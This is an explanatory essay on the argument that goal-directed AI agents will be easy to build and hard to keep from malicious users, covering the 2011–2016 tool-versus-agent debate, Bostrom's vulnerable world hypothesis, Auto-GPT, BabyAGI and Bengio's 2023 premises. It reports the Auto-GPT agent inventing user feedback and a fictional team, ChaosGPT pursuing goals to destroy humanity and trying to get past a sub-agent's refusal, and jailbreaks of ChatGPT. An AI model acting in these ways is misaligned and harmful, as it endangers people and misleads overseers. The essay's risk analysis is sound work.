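# The argument that goal-directed AI will be easy to build and hard to keep from bad actors

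## The claim and the ideas behind it before 2023

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Mila institute in Montreal and a pioneer of modern neural networks, and separately Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argued that a rogue AI can come from human intent as well as from a failure to make AI do what its builders meant. A rogue AI is an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large share of humanity. In their view, once AI systems are capable enough, a person of modest skill will be able to turn one into an agent that pursues a goal on its own. Some people will want to give such an agent a destructive goal, and nobody will be able to keep capable AI away from all of them.

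Bengio set out the premises one by one in May and June 2023, but most of them, and some of the best objections, had appeared earlier.

### The basic concepts

The AI in question is usually a language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This enables it to answer questions and write plans or computer code. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by a large panel of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, but the claim requires only that a malicious person be able to use a model that someone else has developed.

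On its own, a language model produces text. Someone who asks it for a travel plan still has to book the trains. People in this debate call a system that works like this a tool. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. A model becomes an agent when it is placed in a wrapper, which is ordinary software that gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it proposes, such as opening a page or running a command, returns the results and prompts it for the next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software "scaffolding", along with the tools that come with it, such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. Users often state the agent's goal in plain language. Nearly all the difficult work happens inside the model, so the person who writes the wrapper doesn't need to understand how the model works.

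Such an agent can do harm through misalignment or malicious use. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its builders or users intended. In malicious use, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. An agent that wrecks a hospital's network because it misread an instruction is misaligned, but one that wrecks it on its user's orders is doing what that user intended. Making AI do exactly what its user wants would therefore not prevent malicious use, and might make it more dangerous, because the agent would follow harmful orders more reliably.

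Developers try to prevent malicious use by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering out dangerous questions and answers, and checking who holds an account. These safeguards work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers and controls access to it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove, and estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

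### Tool or agent, 2011 to 2016

The idea that a question-answering AI is one short step from an agent is several years older than language models of this kind. It came up in 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was evaluating the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a small organisation that wanted to make sure any superhuman AI would be friendly to humans. Karnofsky discussed his doubts about the institute with one of its supporters, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype.

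In the call and emails of Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky proposed an AI that would work like Google Maps. The user would state a goal, and the program would predict the outcome of every available action, report the best one and stop. Tallinn replied that this arrangement was unstable because someone could, knowingly or through a bug, connect a trivial "master" program to the question-answerer and create a powerful optimiser. The master program is a wrapper, though Tallinn did not use that term. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the AI for which data packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, a goal that would kill everyone if achieved.

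Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely" when considering whether the extra program would be trivial to add. He doubted it because software that can only send packets might achieve less than a well-funded human with a body. He agreed that the question-answerer would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about the person using it. It would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and a greedy or malicious user would have no interest in research on friendliness. The two men disagreed about nearly everything else, but both thought the system was unsafe because it could be misused.

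Karnofsky made the case for tools publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action, its probable effects and other actions that score well, while an agent carries out the best action. In most existing software, a programmer can separate the calculation from what follows it, so Karnofsky thought a general AI could run as a tool too. He argued that it would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, since a program with no parameter to maximise in the world has no reason to deceive its user.

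Karnofsky's definition is clear, but it weakens his case in one respect. If the calculation is separable, anyone who has the tool and can edit the last step also has the agent. Karnofsky came close to saying so when he answered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He wrote that a programmer who did that would be ignoring ordinary caution and would ignore theories of friendliness as well. He thought the right response was security measures "aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs", but he did not describe them. The 2023 claim is largely that such measures would fail.

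Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a planning tool has dangers of its own, because people often cannot check its advice. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold correctly, so the user has to trust it. He also argued that Karnofsky had misjudged ordinary software, because programs that stop and advise a human are a minority, though they are the ones people notice. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without asking, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

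The fullest reply was *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern granted that tools might be safer but argued that they would lose out to agents under competitive pressure. One half of the argument is economic. If a human who approves each decision takes up a share *h* of the total time, the whole process can speed up by at most a factor of 1/*h*, however fast the machine becomes. A trading system that spends half its time on approval can at most double its speed, and a rival without the human will beat it. People also get worse at checking as the machine gets better. In chess tournaments that allowed human-computer teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, later chose among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 increasingly lost games through their own mistakes. Customers also mostly want the result itself, such as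 arriving at their destination, rather than directions for getting there.

The other half of Gwern's argument is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool wherever it has had enough experience to learn when acting helps. It can also do better, because choosing what to look at, what to try and how long to think are actions too, and they improve learning. Gwern's example was Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. That made it about as strong as a professional, and it became superhuman only after it played against itself.

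The economic half has held up better. Language models got their breadth from predicting fixed collections of text, which is about as tool-like as training can be, so general ability did not require agency in the way the essay suggested. Gwern drew a different lesson from this in a note added later, observing that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents convincingly after training only to predict text. Trial-and-error training has since come back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from work done after the initial training, which includes rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics and code.

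A shorter version of the idea does not depend on competition. *Tools want to become agents*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's means. Those means include the tool itself, which may be the most effective thing the owner has, so the best plan may well involve letting the tool act.

Karnofsky moved some way towards his critics. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then led, he said that progress in reinforcement learning (training by reward) had persuaded him that effective agents might be much easier and faster to build than effective tools. He did not give up on tools altogether, but he now saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible.

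Most of this debate concerned what responsible developers would build. The 2023 claim does not depend on their choices, because even if every large company preferred tools, one person could use a wrapper to turn a model into an agent. Gwern makes a similar point only in passing, in an essay about markets and learning, where he writes that people's preferences differ and some will inevitably choose agents.

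### Yampolskiy's pathways

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, focused on malicious people. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorted the ways an AI system might become dangerous by cause and by timing. It listed four causes, each of which could act before or after the system was put to use, making eight pathways.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
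|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Intelligent viruses, autonomous weapons, sabotaged code | Someone orders a safe system to do harm, or hacks it |
| By mistake | Bugs, or goals that do not match human values | Misread commands, or commands the user did not think through |
| Environment | A complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A superhuman system strips out its built-in restraints |

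Some of the cells are fanciful, and Yampolskiy conceded that real cases would blur the line between before and after. The top row is the relevant one here. It includes his forecast that off-the-shelf AI software with what he called a "just add goals" architecture was quite likely to arrive and would make deliberate misuse much easier. Someone could take a system that its developers had made perfectly safe and tell it to do something terrible. A hacker could do harm with an even smaller change, such as flipping one sign in the function that scores a medical system's results so that the system tries to maximise the number of cancer cases.

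Yampolskiy ranked deliberate malevolence above everything else in the table for two reasons. A person who designs an AI to do harm can also build in every other kind of fault. And the sceptics' common objection that the feared behaviours are side effects of particular designs, and may never appear, does not apply to behaviour a designer put there on purpose. He thought that little could be done to defend against malevolent AI once AI was widespread. Some people hoped that an early, benevolent superintelligence would stop anyone from building a malevolent one, but he expected that to fail, either because the malevolent system might come first or because even a superintelligence has practical limits. He also expected little to change until the law treated the deliberate creation of malevolent AI as a crime.

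A year later, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) repeated the ranking. (The second author is evidently a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) The paper also described a companion paper on how somebody might construct a malevolent AI, and defended publishing such work by comparing it to computer security, where researchers routinely publish attacks so that others can build defences. The companion paper implied that a safety mechanism doesn't work unless it resists malevolent people.

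This argument about severity is sound only if the malicious designer is as skilled as the careful one. In theory, the purposeful case includes all the others, but in practice a lone amateur may be unable to build anything as dangerous as what a leading laboratory could release by accident. The "just add goals" forecast matters so much because, if correct, it would mean that amateurs could build something equally dangerous. The argument is also of very little help in judging how likely anyone is to build a dangerous AI on purpose.

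### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, offered a way to think about likelihood in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper that is mostly not about AI. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity does not know how to put a ball back once it has been drawn.

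Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had turned out to be enough to make a nuclear weapon. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the students it expelled would try to guess why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but only after some cities had been destroyed, and fragments of glass would remain for decades. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the world ends up without electricity and under constant surveillance.

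The hypothesis itself is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

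1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance, and so no reliable way to solve coordination problems where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

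Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability, and "easy nukes" is the one that concerns individuals. The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they could use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them.

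The argument depends mainly on Bostrom's assumption that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, whether out of hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity. If *N* people have the means and each has an independent probability *p* of using them, the expected number of attackers is *Np*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom finds it plausible that no punishment would deter a group larger than one person in a million. If *p* is exactly one in a million, the chance of at least one attacker is about 1 per cent when ten thousand people are able to act and 63 per cent when a million are. If everyone in the world could act, about eight billion people, the expected number of attackers would be about eight thousand.

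This is why Bostrom doubts that making people nicer would help much. He estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing people a given black ball would require: it might take hundreds, or one. If that uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, halving the supply covers only about 0.3 (log 2) of one power of ten, or 5 to 10 per cent of the range. The same arithmetic applies to the number of people with access. Shutting out half of them would achieve little, but shutting out all but one in ten thousand could achieve a great deal. Bostrom sees value in restriction while a technology is still hard to use and only specialists have the equipment, because screening those specialists gains time. Restriction fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. The general remedy he describes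 is surveillance of everyone, with cameras and microphones worn around the neck, and he says that he has set aside the well-known objections to it.

This argument makes two assumptions. The size of *p* is a guess, although the philosopher Émile Torres had begun to study what kinds of people would destroy the world if they could before Bostrom's paper appeared. More important, the hypothesis does not identify any particular technology as a black ball. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks many disputes about existential risk depend on this question. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he contrasts Bostrom's world with a "Friendly World" in which such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and asks whether there are "recipes for ruin" that are simple, easily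 executed and immensely destructive. He notes that the answer depends on more than physics. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on the immunity of the people it meets. For AI the equivalent is the strength of the defenders, and the engineer Eric Drexler was among those who asked whether one hostile agent could overcome a world full of other AI systems.

### Hanson's doubt

The economist Robin Hanson responded in November 2018, when Bostrom first circulated the paper. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that many people in the technology world were saying small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes, but that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill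 no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked for a trend. Sandberg found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

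Hanson also worried that extreme cases make bad policy, since equally extreme stories can be told about the harm that too much government could do. The missing trend is the more useful objection, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a specific technology is about to let individuals cause mass destruction. It does not refute the hypothesis, since Bostrom never relied on a trend. A black ball would be a break with the past, and nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of bomb damage up to 1933. For AI, Sandberg's remark suggests a possible answer. If small actors have been held back by the lack of a support team, then software that can plan, write code and work for days without rest might supply one, though in 2018 this was speculation.

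### What was missing

Together, these ideas contain most of the 2023 argument. Tallinn described the wrapper, and Yampolskiy described the malicious user with off-the-shelf software. Bostrom gave a reason to expect that someone, somewhere, would use such software, though none of the three had an actual example of it.

The gap appears in the few lines of code Karnofsky wrote in 2011 to sketch his Google Maps AI. One function predicts the results of actions. Another turns whatever the user typed into a goal, and he described it as just a human-quality function for understanding what the speaker wants. Yudkowsky counted it among the sketch's four "magical" parts, his term for components that nobody had explained how to build. When Gwern wrote, engineers gave agents their goals as a score or a reward for one task, so AlphaGo could not take an order to attack a power grid. GPT-3 could read a goal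 in plain English and play the part of an agent in text. But before 2023 no widely available general model could take a goal in ordinary words, work out the steps and keep going with any success, so nobody could test how easy the wrapper would be to build.

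## Spring 2023: Auto-GPT turns a chatbot into an agent

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor to GPT-3, in March 2023. About two weeks later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards put a program called Auto-GPT on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes Richards as the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, a small company that applies video-game techniques to other kinds of software. Auto-GPT is a wrapper that keeps prompting the model until the model's output indicates that the user's goal has been reached or somebody stops it.

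Auto-GPT spread very fast. By 16 April, about 74,000 GitHub users had given it a star to show they liked it, more than had starred PyTorch, a standard tool for building neural networks. Lifehacker took that count from Jim Fan, an AI scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA, who called Auto-GPT just a fun experiment and warned that most of the impressive demonstrations online were "heavily cherry-picked".

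### How the loop works

Weng (2023), in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, reprinted the standing instructions that Auto-GPT sends to the model. They are in plain English and fill about a page. Each round of the loop goes as follows:

1. The program assembles a prompt. It contains the agent's name and role, up to five goals in the user's own words, some rules, a list of twenty permitted commands, and a record of what has happened so far.
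2. The program sends the prompt to the model over the internet. The model returns its thoughts, its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of its own work, and one command from the list, such as a web search.
3. The program picks the command out of this text and carries it out with ordinary code.
4. The program stores the result and puts it in the next prompt, and the loop starts again.

The commands include searching Google, reading a web page, writing and reading files, running a Python program, posting a tweet and starting another agent to do part of the work. The last command listed marks the task complete and shuts the program down.

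The model has no memory of earlier rounds except what the program gives it. Under its instructions, it has a short-term memory of about 4,000 words, must save anything important to a file immediately, and must make every decision without help from the user. Weng noted that much of Auto-GPT's code only parses the model's answers, because the model sometimes got the format wrong.

By default, Auto-GPT waited for the user's approval before each action. Richards's early installation guide also described a "continuous mode", which removed this step. Users could switch the program from what Karnofsky called a tool to what he called an agent by adding one word to the command that started it. Richards advised against using this mode, warning that the AI might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise.

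### Comparing headphones

In an early demonstration of the loop on a harmless task, according to Lifehacker, a user gave Auto-GPT four goals: research the headphones on the market, list the top five with their pros and cons, include the prices and save the analysis, and then stop. Auto-GPT produced a plain text file that ranked the headphones and gave the price, strengths and weaknesses of each.

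With the commands in Weng's copy, a short version of such a run would go roughly like this. In the first round the model has only the goals, so it plans to find reviews and issues a command to search for the year's best headphones. The program runs the search and stores a list of links. In the second round the model receives those links, picks a review site and issues a command to read it and find out which headphones the reviewers preferred and what they cost. The program fetches the page and stores an answer. In the third round the model has names and prices, so it writes out its top five and issues a command to save them in a file. In the fourth it checks the record against the goals, finds nothing left to do and issues the command to stop. A real run would probably visit several sites and take more rounds.

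The program has no code specific to headphones. The goals are a few lines of text in the prompt, and a user can create a different agent by replacing them. This is very close to the "just add goals" software that Yampolskiy forecast in 2015. But if the model skips the second round and makes up the prices, the program still saves the file, because no part of the loop checks whether what the model writes is true.

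### BabyAGI

A software developer wrote Auto-GPT, but its best-known rival, BabyAGI, was the work of Yohei Nakajima, a partner at Untapped Capital, a venture capital firm in Seattle. He told Kahn that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer, and that he was new to GitHub. He had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as a business co-founder, and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He posted a prototype on Twitter, and a friend named it after "artificial general intelligence".

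The version he released was 140 lines long, and only 105 of those were code. The program keeps a list of tasks and sends the model three kinds of request: to do the task at the top of the list, to propose new tasks based on the result and the overall objective, and to put the list in order. It then takes the next task and repeats the process.

Nakajima's original program could not act on the world, because it prompted the model to carry out a task and got only text back. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to a later version, explains that without tools the program lists tasks but produces no concrete results from executing them. LangChain, which makes software for linking prompts together, and several other developers soon published versions that could act on the internet.

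Using one of these programs took less skill than writing one. Following the Auto-GPT guide meant installing Python, copying the program, pasting in a key from OpenAI and typing a few commands. Lifehacker said that knowing how to code would help but wasn't necessary, and pointed readers to websites that ran similar agents in a browser. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware received $18 of free credit from OpenAI on one account and $5 on another. He found that a single request might cost less than a penny, but longer runs could become expensive. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an accidental bill from OpenAI, though he also thought such agents might become hard to control.

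These examples support the premise that agents are easy to build once someone else has built the model. Within weeks, Bengio was citing Auto-GPT as evidence that agents are easy to build. But an investor could make one in 105 lines only because OpenAI had already done nearly all the work. Every round of the loop still ran through OpenAI's computers, so the company could refuse a request or close an account. Nathan Benaich, another investor Kahn interviewed, expected that such agents might one day run on free models as capable as GPT-4.

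### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after Auto-GPT came out, an unnamed user posted a YouTube video of a modified version called ChaosGPT. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the user described the agent as destructive, power-hungry and manipulative. Its five goals were to wipe out humanity, take over the world, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people to control them, and live forever. The user ran it in continuous mode, and the video showed Richards's warning against doing so, as Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT 'Wants To Destroy Humanity'* notes.

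The agent wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans so that it could plan how to use them. Futurism transcribed its three-step plan from the video: search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and work the weapons into its long-term strategy. The search led it to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), it then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

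ChaosGPT then started a second agent, running the older model GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons further. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to get round the refusal, failed, and went back to searching Google itself. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only results were two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One asked readers to consider what would happen if ChaosGPT got hold of a Tsar Bomba, and the other called for the elimination of humanity. The publicity brought a larger audience. Know Your Meme counted more than 119,000 views of the video within a week, and on 9 April the account began trying to recruit internet personalities to its cause.

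In the video, ChaosGPT used only abilities that Auto-GPT already offered. The list of commands that Weng copied two months later includes searching, tweeting and starting another agent. The Decoder noted with some amusement that ChaosGPT planned to manipulate people only within the law. That limit also seems to have come from Auto-GPT, whose standing instructions tell the model to prefer simple strategies "with no legal complications".

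The sources disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder reported that it ran on GPT-3.5, while *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) described it as a project that had turned GPT-4 into an autonomous agent. Either is possible, because Auto-GPT was presented as a showcase for GPT-4 but had a setting for people who had access only to GPT-3.5. If The Decoder is right, ChaosGPT's failure is weaker evidence about what GPT-4 could have done. It would also mean that the same model wrote plans for destroying humanity and, in another conversation, refused to help with them, so its safeguards worked in only one of the two cases.

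ChaosGPT is good evidence that giving an agent a destructive goal is easy and that, when the software is public, somebody will try it within days. Because its maker's motives are unknown, it's poor evidence about how many people want to destroy humanity. The maker filmed the attempt and put it on YouTube, so they may well have wanted an audience, and nobody has shown that they meant any harm. Futurism found the motivations behind the experiment more worrying than anything the program achieved. Those motivations would matter less if the agent were competent, because the program pursues whatever goal its user types, even one typed as a joke.

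Hendrycks and colleagues called this agent "merely a warning" because it could not form long-term plans, hack into computers, or survive and spread on its own.

### Why the agents failed

Agents given harmless goals that spring did not perform much better. The Tom's Hardware reviewer asked Auto-GPT for a three-page website for an invented web design company, with a privacy policy stating that the company did not collect or sell user data. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, Auto-GPT had produced three pages, but the privacy policy listed the kinds of personal data the company might collect. Auto-GPT also made up a team of experienced developers and praised them on the home page.

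On another task, writing a tutorial about Windows, the agent said it should test the draft on a group of users. The reviewer approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the agent reported that it had refined the tutorial based on their feedback, although it had no users to ask and had barely changed the text. When asked for five tutorials, BabyAGI wrote the first, then replaced its whole task list and started again at number one, until the reviewer stopped it.

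Weng traced problems like these to three limits of the models. They could take in only so much text at once, so an agent lost track of its instructions and what it had already done. They planned badly over long stretches and struggled to change course after an unexpected error. They also communicated with their tools in ordinary language, and could make formatting mistakes or occasionally decline to follow an instruction.

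A better wrapper could help with some of this, but the wrappers of 2023 added little. *GAIA* (2023) introduced a test of general assistants with questions at three levels of difficulty. One question asks for the city where the specimens described in a particular paper ended up, so an assistant has to find the right papers, read them and reply with a single name. *Eliza* (2025), a paper about another agent system, lists scores on this test for both Auto-GPT and GPT-4. Auto-GPT answered about 15 per cent of the easiest questions, against 10 per cent for GPT-4. At the middle level it answered 0.6 per cent, against 1.9 per cent for GPT-4, and neither answered any of the hardest questions. These scores are now out of date. The best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8 per cent of the test's public questions, and agents have improved a great deal since.

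The loop did better on narrower work. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) tested Auto-GPT-style agents on online decision-making tasks and compared them with systems trained on those specific tasks by imitating examples. With GPT-4 and a straightforward prompt, the general-purpose agent outperformed the specialized systems. The loop's performance depended on how well the model handled each step, so it could be quite good at a confined task even if it was useless for building a website. The Tom's Hardware reviewer concluded that agents would improve as the models did, since Auto-GPT only chained the models' answers together.

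### The arithmetic of compounding error

Chaining answers together also makes long tasks hard. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and the task needs *t* correct steps, the agent completes the task with probability *p*^*t*. An agent that is 95 per cent reliable per step completes a 20-step task about 36 per cent of the time, and one that is 99 per cent reliable completes it about 82 per cent of the time.

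| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | about 693 steps |

The last column comes from solving *p*^*H* = 0.5 for the length *H*, which gives *H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. When *p* is close to 1, this is roughly 0.7 divided by the error rate, so raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets an agent handle tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. The failures of 2023 were therefore a poor guide to how long agents would stay incompetent.

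The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that every step is equally reliable, that steps fail independently, and that the agent can't repair a mistake. Auto-GPT's errors often led to more errors because it saved false statements and then treated them as facts, which makes the real odds of success worse than the formula's. Repairing mistakes improves the odds. If an agent makes an error on 5 per cent of its steps but notices and fixes four out of five of those errors, it is in effect 99 per cent reliable, and its chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from 36 to 82 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that real models' accuracy varies from step to step and that they may correct themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, found that measured results fall both above and below the simple curve.

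Researchers still disagree about how good the approximation is. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord found that the available measurements fitted well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks about a third that long. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

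*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle this, because some tasks are simply harder than others. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent reliable per step on half of its tasks and 90 per cent reliable on the other half. At first it fails on 5.5 per cent of steps overall. After 20 steps the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, so most of those still running are easy. The overall failure rate has dropped to about 2 per cent, even though the rate within each task never changed. The paper proposes running the same tasks repeatedly to tell the two explanations apart.

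A malicious user can also run the same task repeatedly, so the low odds of a single attempt are only partly reassuring. If one attempt has a 36 per cent chance of success, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds. A 100-step plan at 95 per cent reliability per step would need about 117 attempts for an even chance, which would be tedious to run by hand but not necessarily with a program in continuous mode. This calculation holds only if failure has little consequence. An ignored tweet has none, but a failed break-in can alert the people defending the network and make the next attempt harder.

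## May and June 2023: the argument set out step by step

ChaosGPT had the most destructive goals its maker could think of, but at first it produced only two tweets. The case for worrying depended on what would happen when someone put a far more capable model into the same loop. Bengio worked through that case in a May 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, and again in June in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue with an imaginary sceptic. He wrote the FAQ partly to check his own reasoning, and admitted he would have liked someone to convince him not to worry. He had once expected superhuman AI to take 20 to 100 years, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he changed this to 5 to 20 years, with 95 per cent confidence.

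### The May post

Bengio structured the post like a short proof, with two definitions, two hypotheses and three claims. He defined a "potentially rogue AI" as a system that could do catastrophic harm, whether or not it ever does. He then defined an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets goals and acts to achieve them. These goals can be steps towards something a person asked for, so a system doesn't need desires of its own to qualify. Auto-GPT arguably qualified when it decided to look up headphone reviews, though it was much too weak to be dangerous.

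The first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. Bengio wrote that anyone who rejects this must either believe in some supernatural ingredient or deny that intelligence consists of computations that could run on other hardware.

The second hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally become more intelligent than a human. It could copy itself onto many machines, pool what the copies learned, and read the whole internet. Bengio conceded that the brain has evolved ways of learning that AI still lacks. But a brain runs on about 12 watts, while the computers that train a leading language model use about a million, so engineers may be able to try designs that need too much power to have evolved in a brain.

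From these he drew three claims. Claim 1 is that someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously. Engineers already train goal-directed systems by reward, so only the superintelligence is missing. Claim 2 is that such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio acknowledged that this follows almost directly from the definitions. In his example, an AI asked to fix climate change designs a virus that kills much of the population, because humans are the main obstacle and nobody explained clearly enough what counts as harm. Claim 3 is that people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles of superintelligence, since over two decades of research suggest that alignment is difficult.

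All three claims are about what is possible. Bengio himself raised the objection that people may never build a rogue AI even if they could, and his reply starts with a section called "Genocidal Humans".

### From possible to likely

In Bengio's view, the fastest route to a rogue AI is for someone with the right skills and means to build one on purpose, with the explicit goal of destroying humanity or part of it. He thought this simpler and better understood than the ways an AI might go wrong by accident. Hatred, anger and psychosis already lead people to violence, but individuals have generally lacked the means to cause a global catastrophe. A public recipe for rogue AI would give them the means. Written out in full, the argument has eight premises:

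1. *Machines can match human intelligence.* Bengio argues for this from the biology of the brain and appeals to a scientific consensus.
2. *Machines that learn as well as humans would surpass them.* He argues for this from the advantages of copying, memory and reading speed.
3. *Someone will discover how to build such a machine.* He assumes this in May. He writes that a recipe for rogue AI is only a matter of time "according to Claim 3", but Claim 3 covers only what people could do once they know the principles. In June he supported the premise by pointing to the billions of dollars going into AI research, and allowed that the discovery might still take decades.
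4. *Whoever has the machine can turn it into an agent with a goal of their choice.* He argues for this from training by reward, from Auto-GPT and from the fact that users can state goals in plain language.
5. *Many people will have access to what they need.* He argues for this from two trends. If hardware keeps getting cheaper and open-source developers keep playing a leading role, any hacker will probably be able to write instructions for a freely available model.
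6. *At least one of them will want a catastrophe and try to cause it.* He argues for this from the history of human violence, without estimating how many such people there are.
7. *Safeguards will not stop that person.* He argues for this from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to avoid bad behaviour. Within a few months, users had found "jailbreaks", prompts that got round the training.
8. *The agent will succeed.* He gives no separate argument for this in May, and relies on the agent being more intelligent than the people it attacks.

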